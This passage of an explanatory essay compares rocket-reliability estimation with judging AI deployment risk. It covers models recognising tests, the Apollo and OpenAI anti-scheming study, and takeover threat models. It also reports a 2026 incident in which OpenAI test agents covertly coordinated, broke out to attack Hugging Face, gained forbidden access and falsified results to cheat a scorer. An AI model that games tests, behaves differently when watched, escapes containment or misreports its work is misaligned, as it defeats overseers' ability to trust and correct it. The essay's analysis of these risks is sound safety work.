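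After the loss, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested identical valves on the ground. From tests lasting no more than a few hundred hours, NASA estimated that one or two grams of oxidiser could have leaked through during the cruise even if no valve was faulty. A few tenths of a gram in the fuel line would have been a serious concern, so a fairly short test before launch could have revealed the leak. The explosion was harder to reproduce. Most tests that mixed the two liquids produced no surge in pressure, although one produced a surge of thousands of pounds per square inch. None simulated zero gravity.

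Ground tests could have revealed the probable cause, but only if someone had suspected the valves. The Space Force requires engines to be tested beyond expected loads, but such testing would have helped only if engineers had also chosen the right condition to exceed. A test lasting twice the planned five days would still have been far too short.

### A first flight that matched its ground tests

Deep Space 1, launched in 1998, was the first spacecraft to use an ion engine as its main propulsion beyond Earth orbit. In *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young called it a successful demonstration of many new technologies, including ion propulsion.

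An ion engine produces a weak but steady push by expelling electrically charged gas for thousands of hours. Before launching the Deep Space 1 probe, NASA ran an engine of the same design for more than 8,000 hours in a vacuum chamber. In space, the probe's engine produced close to the thrust that ground measurements had predicted. It cut out a few minutes into its first run, but controllers restarted it two weeks later and it completed the mission.

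These ground tests worked because the conditions that mattered were known and could be reproduced on Earth. The engine needs a vacuum, and its main long-term risk is gradual wear, so a long run in a vacuum chamber is close to real use. Mars Observer's valves faced a similar risk from long exposure, but no one had tested them for it.

### Systems that recognise a test

A valve leaks at the same rate whether or not anyone is testing it, so engineers can improve a test by making its physical conditions more realistic. An AI model, however, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness.

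Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tried the models in more than 180 scenarios unlike those used in training. The training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

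After this training, the models' written reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test more often. In one experimental training run, the model showed awareness of a test in 20.6 per cent of cases, up from 2 per cent. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers varied how much the models reasoned about being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the models thought they were in a test and more common when they did not, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

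These figures count only the cases in which a model writes down its suspicion. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured more directly how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

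| Developer | Scores, oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

Four models with openly available weights scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Li and colleagues treat their method as giving an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it on its own. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

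Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This shows that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but the researchers had trained this model to do so. The paper also describes a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up to the Apollo Research and OpenAI study, report that awareness of tests has already influenced the results of tests for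 misaligned behaviour. The effect probably varies with the model and the behaviour being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Vesely and Colon's formula for hidden faults can be used to estimate how much a system's ability to recognise tests could weaken a clean test record. In their example, if a fault would show up in a quarter of tests, 16 clean tests raise the probability of no fault from 50 to 99 per cent. If a faulty system recognises four in five tests and behaves well in those, the fault shows up in only 5 per cent of tests, and the same 16 results raise the probability to only 69 per cent. If it recognises every test, the results provide no evidence. A model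 may also misbehave in a simulation because it can tell that nothing real is at stake, which makes it look worse than it is.

### Testing weak systems to learn about strong ones

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website that accompanies their 2025 book on the dangers of artificial superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no safe test of an AI system can include the most important condition of its use, a realistic option of taking over. Developers have to make the system safe before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and their safety measures must still work once it is.

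They compare this to someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well in the town because the residents can still remove him, so his behavior there is weak evidence of what he would do in command of an army.

Developers might try to reproduce the conditions of use by convincing a weak AI system that it has a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only systems "dumb enough to be fooled". A system that has found a real escape route itself is in a different situation from one that developers have told about a fake route. Developers could also study a system's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but that prediction depends on a theory of how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable. The first real test of the theory would be the situation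 it was supposed to make safe. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that researchers should stop pushing AI forward.

One reply is that capability grows in steps. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can check at every step whether their safety methods still work, and each model is evidence about the next. Developers can also release a model to a small group first, which is closer to full use than a laboratory test because the users bring real tasks.

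Small steps in capability help only if behaviour also changes gradually. A system that cooperates because it expects to be caught might change its behaviour once it no longer expects that, even if it is only slightly more capable than its predecessor. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Mars Observer, which was lost even though it travelled continuously to Mars. A limited release reproduces ordinary use but may not give the system the access or opportunities it would have later. Small steps and limited releases are therefore better at revealing faults that appear in everyday use than behaviour that depends on a system having real power.

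Yudkowsky and Soares show that tests on weak AI systems cannot guarantee how strong ones will behave, but a method that works on weak systems may still work on strong ones, just as the results of the ion engine's ground tests carried over. Engineers had good reason to expect those results to carry over because they understood how the engine wore out. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers lack a comparable understanding of their systems.

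### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Even tests that match real use exactly may be too few to reveal rare behaviors. A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate, from the smaller number of queries, how likely rare behaviors are to appear in the larger number.

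Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. The chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour is its elicitation probability, p. Developers can measure p by sampling many answers or calculating the probability of a particular harmful one, even if the behaviour never appears in an ordinary test. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p, and a larger release will include queries with even higher p.

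Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

One method ranks the queries by score and fits a straight line to the ten highest, plotting score against the logarithm of the query's rarity. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect a straight line. In practice, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

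Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10^-6 and 10^-4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold step, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries have at least a 10^-2.67 chance, or about 1 in 460, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 have at least a 10^-1.78 chance, or about 1 in 60.

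| Rarity of the query | Chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few queries it starts from. If the second measurement had been 1 in 32,000, about a third of its actual value, the last row would be about 1 in 340.

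Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, against about 250 for a simpler method, although most of the largest errors involved very small probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time. The largest release they simulated was about a thousand times the size of the test.

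The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past use or from a small trial release. They acknowledge that this doesn't account for changes over time, and that people trying to misuse a model may change their queries in response to its answers.

The assumption matters because a test can miss rare types of query that appear in use. A type that makes up 1 in 10,000 real queries has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a test of 1,000, yet would appear about 100 times in a million. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows mathematically that such a gap can make the forecast far too low. It also tests the forecasting method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting how likely a response was to begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. The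 paper proposes penalising the forecast error during training to make models easier to forecast. In two small experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates rare failures directly instead of extrapolating. The method is to alter a model so that harmful answers are more common, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10 and the original gives the same answer 1 time in 100,000, each occurrence in the sample counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. A few hundred samples can then estimate a probability that would otherwise take hundreds of thousands.

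Such estimates are hard to check when failures are very rare. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) agreed closely with direct sampling wherever the researchers could compare the two, but they make no claim about its accuracy for rarer failures. They must also specify in advance which distribution of prompts they are estimating for, and an estimate that is correct for that distribution can still be wrong for the queries people actually send.

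### Scoring predictions after release

The most direct way to check whether tests predict a model's behaviour in use is to forecast that behaviour before release and compare the forecast with what happens afterwards. OpenAI researchers did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write replies in them, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared predicted and actual rates in 60 cases across three releases. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 comparisons were retrospective, but the researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecast without seeing the outcome.

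The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed substantially. Among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the assumption of no change in 8 of 11 cases, and it beat a test based on deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases where the researchers could compare them. For smaller changes, it beat the no-change assumption in only three of nine cases and the difficult prompts in two of five. If the simulation and the no-change assumption were equally good, the simulation would still win at least 8 of 11 cases by luck about one time in nine, so its advantage is promising but not firmly established.

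*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models judged simulated conversations to be tests about as rarely as they did real ones, whereas they recognised traditional tests more often. This addresses one of the main reasons for doubting tests of AI. But the earlier part of each simulated conversation comes from another model. Li and colleagues found that traces of the earlier model still affected whether a conversation looked real after they replaced its last nine messages. The OpenAI researchers measured the resulting error by having GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and those of GPT-5.2.

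Outsiders cannot easily repeat this work because companies keep user conversations private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether outsiders could use public collections of conversations instead. If so, independent evaluators could publish forecasts before a release and score them afterwards.

Forecasts of this kind can show how well tests predict the faults that users encounter in ordinary conversations. They would be stronger evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares if they also held up for releases that gave models much more capability or access than before. A record from small updates alone would fit both sides' views. Until some system is actually able to take over, neither side can score a forecast of what a system would do in that position.

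## Whether a first failure can be survived and corrected

A fault that testing misses does less harm if people can notice the resulting failure, stop the system and repair it. Reliability growth models apply only if the engineers are still there after a failure and able to try again. SpaceX lost several Starships and kept flying because the failures left the company, its factories and its staff intact. People disagree about whether the first serious failure of a very capable AI system would leave its developers able to try again.

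A simple calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose every attempt fails with probability q, and a share s of failures are survivable, meaning that the developer can try again. Let P be the chance of reaching a success before an unsurvivable failure. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails survivably and the developer is back at the start, so P = (1 − q) + q × s × P. Solving for P gives

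P = (1 − q)/(1 − q × s)

The table uses the failure rates that the FAA's 2005 guide found for new and experienced rocket developers. The rates are illustrations, not estimates for AI.

| Share of failures that are survivable | Chance of success if 73% of attempts fail | Chance of success if 28% of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 72% |
| Half | 43% | 84% |
| 90% | 79% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

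The formula keeps q constant, so a developer who repairs faults between attempts would do better than this. Even without learning, a developer who usually fails will eventually succeed if every failure is survivable. If no failure is survivable, only the probability of success on the first attempt matters.

### Projects that allow one attempt

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that artificial superintelligence belongs in the top row. He accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems and that some mistakes with a superintelligence would be minor, but he claims that a severe enough mistake would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. A project can have repeatable parts without being repeatable as a whole. He gives the example of a shoe company, which can redesign a shoe many times but usually can't start again once its money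 and staff are gone.

He also argues that engineers can't rely on a plan for correcting mistakes, because the plan may fail too. His example is Viking 1, a NASA lander that had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. The lander could accept new software by radio, so in November 1982 controllers sent an update to manage the battery better. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could no longer receive a correction. Controllers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

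Viking 1 shows how a repair channel can fail, but it is a poor example of a project that allowed only one attempt. The lander had already outlasted the roughly 90 days NASA planned for it, so the mission was a success before the failure. The radio link reduced the risk of losing the lander but did not eliminate it, which is close to what Yudkowsky says about such measures. A second link that the update could not overwrite would have survived this particular mistake.

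The accident also shows why the share of survivable failures is hard to estimate from minor faults. Viking's engineers could repair a fault in the battery software as long as the antenna worked, but they could not repair a fault in the antenna software. They damaged their own means of repair by accident. Yudkowsky worries that a capable AI system would have reasons to damage its engineers' means of repair deliberately.

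### What makes an attempt critical

People who share this worry often say that developers must make AI safe on the "first critical try". In 2024 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examined what this could mean, using the example of drinking from a bottle of water. The drinker relies on the water not containing a deadly poison and could not learn from being wrong, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. Having only one attempt therefore doesn't show that the attempt will probably fail. Yudkowsky argues for that separately, on the grounds that researchers understand AI systems far less well than NASA understood its probes.

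Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in similar enough conditions where the stakes are lower. The disagreement is then about whether such conditions exist for AI, which depends on how far results from weak systems carry over to strong ones.

He defines the first critical try as the first time an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans if it tried. Until then, people are safe from a takeover even if the AI would like one, because the attempt would fail. After that, their safety depends on what the AI chooses to do.

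The definition makes the dispute clearer, but the moment it describes may be hard to identify. As Carlsmith notes, an attempted takeover would have some probability of success, so there may be a series of systems with steadily better chances instead of a single threshold. Developers may not know when they have reached that moment. The definition also leaves out failures that people could stop but don't, for example because they have come to depend on a system too much to switch it off.

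Carlsmith then distinguishes four versions of the advantage. He counts copies of a model that work towards the same goals as one AI.

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | How people might prevent this situation |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI | That AI tries | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any one AI |
| A group of AIs that coordinate | All of them agree to try | Depend less on AIs to restrain one another, or keep them from coordinating |
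| A group of AIs acting separately within a short time | Many seek power at once, for example during a war | Very hard to prevent, because stopping communication isn't enough |
| A group of AIs acting separately over a long time | People fail to correct one attempt after another | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

If people can prevent all four situations, they will face no critical attempt of these kinds. Carlsmith thinks it is plausible that no single AI will ever be able to take over, and he thinks people should work towards this. He is less hopeful about groups of AIs, because at some point the only way to restrain one powerful AI may be to use others, and together they might be able to take over. He notes that they might not be able to if they have no private way to communicate. Relying on that lack of communication is still a critical bet, but on what the AIs are able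 to do instead of what they choose to do.

### A series of tests or a single launch

Optimists think AI development looks more like a flight-test programme than a single launch, because developers can widen a system's access in stages, and if something goes wrong along the way, the developers, their rivals, the courts and regulators can still demand a correction.

In a comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, AI safety researcher Sam Marks agrees that each level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. But he thinks that work with weaker systems can lower this chance substantially. That work includes research on controlling AI, strengthening the world's defences, and getting weaker AI systems to help with the research. How much it helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use that time, and how closely the weaker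 systems resemble the stronger ones.

A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is much more pessimistic but describes the same two ways to avoid a critical first attempt. Realistic tests can make a critical attempt no longer the first of its kind, and layers of monitoring can make it no longer critical. He expects several critical attempts as each generation of AI helps to build the next. If each attempt has an independent one in three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is 56 per cent, and the chance of no failures in five is 13 per cent.

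Marks's view changes this calculation because the chance of failure falls between attempts. If it starts at one in three and halves each time, the chance of surviving the whole series never drops below about 47 per cent. This resembles reliability growth, except that rocket engineers learn from the failures they are trying to prevent, while AI developers would have to learn from successes and lesser failures because the first critical failure ends the series.

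*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, an online essay, offers another reason for hope, which is that engineers don't need to build the same bridge a hundred times to know that it will stand. But bridge builders can rely on well-tested theory and thousands of earlier bridges. AI developers would need a comparable basis before the analogy could support much confidence.

Pessimists reply that the lesser failures come from systems that could not have stopped people from correcting them. Like Bob's behavior as a mock dictator, a system's acceptance of correction while others are in control is weak evidence of what it will do once they are not. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. He expects them to reach agreements that leave people out, and if relying on such checks failed, nobody could try another plan.

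This reply identifies a gap in the evidence, since a list of corrected failures leaves out any that people couldn't correct. But the reply doesn't show that correction will fail once a system can resist it. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay think the disagreement is about how much people can learn from the lesser failures, which nobody on either side has measured.

### The attack on Hugging Face

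In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, with some safeguards switched off. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

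Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

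OpenAI had several warnings. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the agents' activity in a test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
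| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

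OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but many had already stopped on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine.

OpenAI then blocked the test and began shutting down the research model. On 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything that used this family of models, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version. OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August.

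Among the lasting changes, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in tests. If responders receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can restart it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident, and the next one may look different. METR's investigators did not assess the safeguards or the planned changes, which were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

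The incident supports the optimists in several ways. The failure was survivable, an outside company noticed it, and the developer stopped the model, published an account and changed its procedures. Some agents refused to take part. Agents did try to falsify records of their own actions, but Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that they were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

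Other parts of the record support the pessimists. OpenAI's engineers repaired the internal service on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had internet access again. A growth model that counted this repair as a large improvement would have been wrong within days. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained falsified results. The tests were small and obvious, but investigators need accurate records to find out what went wrong.

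The incident also bears on Carlsmith's hope that AIs might have no private way to coordinate. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, but they found a way to communicate. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. Nearly all the agents came from one or two models by the same developer, so the incident is weaker evidence about whether AIs from different companies would cooperate.

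None of these agents was in a position to take over, and the reports do not describe an organised effort to resist shutdown. The attack therefore tested how quickly people notice and stop a failure, but not what happens when a system tries to prevent its own correction.

### Observations that would show a deployment is recoverable

A deployment is recoverable if people can notice a serious failure, stop the system and repair the damage before it becomes permanent. Developers and outside auditors could look for evidence of this before and during a release:

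- Responders notice planted failures quickly enough. Auditors could stage failures without warning and compare the response time with how fast real harm would spread. If responders caught 29 out of 29, the zero-failure formula would support a detection rate of at least 90 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, for failures like the staged ones.
- A shutdown reaches every copy. Auditors could hide a few running copies and see whether staff find them. OpenAI found another version six days after its staff had reported the shutdown complete.
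- The means of correction work even if the system controls everything else. Testers could give it administrator access to the rest of the network, in isolation from the outside world, and check that the shutdown controls and activity records still work.
- Repairs last. After fixing a fault, developers could recreate the conditions that caused it and give the system more time and computing power than before.
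- Early warnings lead to pauses, including some that turn out to be unnecessary. A company that has never stopped a run over a false alarm may be waiting for too much proof.
- Users can manage without the system. If a hospital or a power company can't switch it off for a day, people may hesitate to stop it in an emergency.

Good results would be strong evidence that people could correct ordinary faults and incidents like the one in July. They would be weaker evidence about a system that recognises a drill and cooperates until it has a real chance to escape. To cover that case, testers would have to instruct the system to defeat the controls and give it every reasonable advantage, such as inside knowledge and help from human experts. If it still failed by a wide margin, its developers would not need to rely as much on its good intentions. They would need to repeat the exercise for each more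 capable model. A narrowing margin would be a reason to stop before an attempt succeeded.

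## Trying to bound the first deployment of a transformative AI system

Every method for estimating an unflown rocket's chance of success can also produce an estimate for an undeployed AI system. The most useful estimate for someone deciding whether to deploy the system is a lower bound, the smallest chance of success that the evidence supports. This bound depends on what counts as success, so the analyst has to define success first.

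### Defining success

Suppose a first deployment succeeds if, in its first year, it causes no irreversible loss of human control and no mass harm, such as a million deaths. The estimated chance of success depends on every part of this definition.

The chance of success falls as the period it covers gets longer. If the risk of failure were a constant 1 per cent a year, for example, the chance of success would be 99 per cent over one year, 90 per cent over ten and 61 per cent over fifty. But the risk may not be constant. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals could behave well long after deployment, because seizing power would not yet be worth the risk of detection. In that case, a first year without failure would be only weak evidence that the tenth will be safe.

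Counting more kinds of harm also lowers the chance of success. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people, whether or not it escapes their control. In his example, a member of a doomsday cult asks it for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A system that complied would cause mass harm while obeying a human. Suppose the risk of losing control is 5 per cent and the risk of such misuse is 10 per cent, and the two are independent. The chance of success is then 95 per cent counting only loss of control and 85.5 per cent counting both.

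The analyst also has to decide whether to count altered copies of the system as part of the deployment. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic agents. If people could remove a transformative system's safeguards as cheaply, an estimate that excluded altered copies would miss much of the harm.

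It also matters when the count starts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a count that started at public release would have missed them.

### Borrowing a failure rate

The table applies three rocket records to an AI deployment, treating the deployment as another launch. The last row instead uses earlier AI models, assuming an illustrative count of 50 with no failures, and applies Laplace's rule to get a probability.

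| Borrowed class | Failures | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| First two flights, highest-risk group of new rocket operators | 10 in 14 | 29% |
| First flights of new rockets, 2025–26 | 5 in 12 | 58% |
| First two flights of new models and variants, experienced American developers | 15 in 151 | 90% |
| Earlier AI models, counting only irreversible failures (illustrative) | 0 in 50 | 98% |

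The choice of class affects the result far more than the uncertainty within a class. Cross and Vesely's bounds on the chance of failure for their American vehicles, 1 in 16 and 1 in 7, put the chance of success between 86 and 94 per cent, a range of 8 points, while the estimates from the four classes span 69 points.

Averaging the classes still requires choosing weights, and neither class's record shows which weights are right. Weighting the new rockets of 2025 and 2026 and the earlier AI models equally gives a 78 per cent chance of success. Giving the rockets a tenth of the weight and the models the rest raises it to 94 per cent.

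The rocket counts also measure a different kind of failure. A launch fails if the payload does not reach orbit, while the AI deployment fails only if the harm is mass or irreversible. To use the new rockets' 42 per cent failure rate, an analyst would have to guess what share of serious AI failures would cause such harm. A share of one in ten gives a 96 per cent chance of success, and one in two gives 79 per cent. Both shares are illustrative, and the real one cannot be found in launch records.

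### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe step by step. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. He broke the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

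| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
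| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave his lowest probabilities to premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment unless a system deceived its testers, and he was unsure how common such deception would be. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but far less severe than everyone being disempowered.

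He rounded the product to 5 per cent and suggested adding a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that the premises did not cover. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the six premises in the report. The original total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he entered low and high values for every premise. He reported that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

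Carlsmith's running products show again how much the definition of success matters. If building such systems becomes possible, making premise 1 certain, his original figures give an 8 per cent chance of existential catastrophe and a 21 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar failure. The chance of success is therefore 92 per cent if success means avoiding existential catastrophe, and 79 per cent if it means avoiding a trillion-dollar failure. Both estimates cover every system deployed by 2070, so the risk from the first one alone should be lower, though these figures aren't enough to calculate by how much.

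### Multiplied premises and omitted paths

Carlsmith lists several objections to multiplying the probabilities of premises, one of which is that the answer depends on how many premises there are. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. If someone never gives a premise more than 80 per cent, their probability for the conclusion is at most 51 per cent with three premises, 26 per cent with six and 11 per cent with ten. Laplace's rule causes a similar problem when an analyst applies it to each stage of a rocket.

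Another objection is that people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a 90 per cent chance of being true if it is hard and a 20 per cent chance if it is easy. Each premise alone has a 55 per cent chance, and multiplying these gives 17 per cent. But if one premise is true, the problem is more likely to be hard, which makes the other premises more likely too. An analyst who updated correctly would use 55, 77 and 87 per cent, which gives the right answer of 37 per cent.

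To check for such biases, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He also restated it as an argument that things would go well, and got about 95 per cent. He doubted that these versions did much to prevent bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had made the numbers consistent. Using fewer premises is also risky, since one broad premise can hide several conditions that all have to hold.

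The paths to catastrophe that Carlsmith left out matter more for a bound. A catastrophe could happen without all six of his premises being true, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives. He therefore describes his estimate as a lower bound on the risk of a power-seeking catastrophe. He also excluded people misusing AI, which is Nielsen's main concern, and other kinds of misalignment. Even if all six of his probabilities were exactly right, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be at most 95 per cent. Someone deciding whether to deploy needs to know the minimum chance of avoiding it, and adding up known paths gives that only if the list is complete.

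### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Several researchers have tried to adapt probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why methods based on component failure rates don't transfer directly. Engineers can find a failure rate for each generator, line and transformer in a power grid and combine them, but nobody can yet divide a large AI model into parts with known failure rates. A model may also fail in ways its designers never listed, and its failure probability can change as it learns or as developers retrain it.

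Wisakanto and colleagues start from what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors imagine each of these in turn at its highest plausible level, holding the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They use event trees and fault trees to trace the paths to that harm. For each path they choose a likelihood and a severity from broad bands, often spanning a factor of ten, because there are too few past cases to support exact probabilities. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. The team takes the highest reasonable estimate.

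Probability bands represent uncertainty better than exact figures, but they widen quickly when multiplied. For example, a hypothetical path with three steps, each with a probability between 3 and 30 per cent, has an overall probability between 1 in 37,000 and 1 in 37. Wisakanto and colleagues also think that a single figure for a whole system hides which risks it comes from, so their tool groups the risks into categories. They chose to cover many risks roughly instead of a few precisely, which makes omitting a path less likely but can't show that none are missing.

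Other researchers do want a probability for every step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate quantities such as the annual probability of a specific failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats experts' probabilities as degrees of belief, which analysts can update with new test results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this kind of modelling to hacking, where investigators have records of past attacks. Estimates for irreversible loss of control would depend much more on the experts' starting beliefs, because no such records exist.

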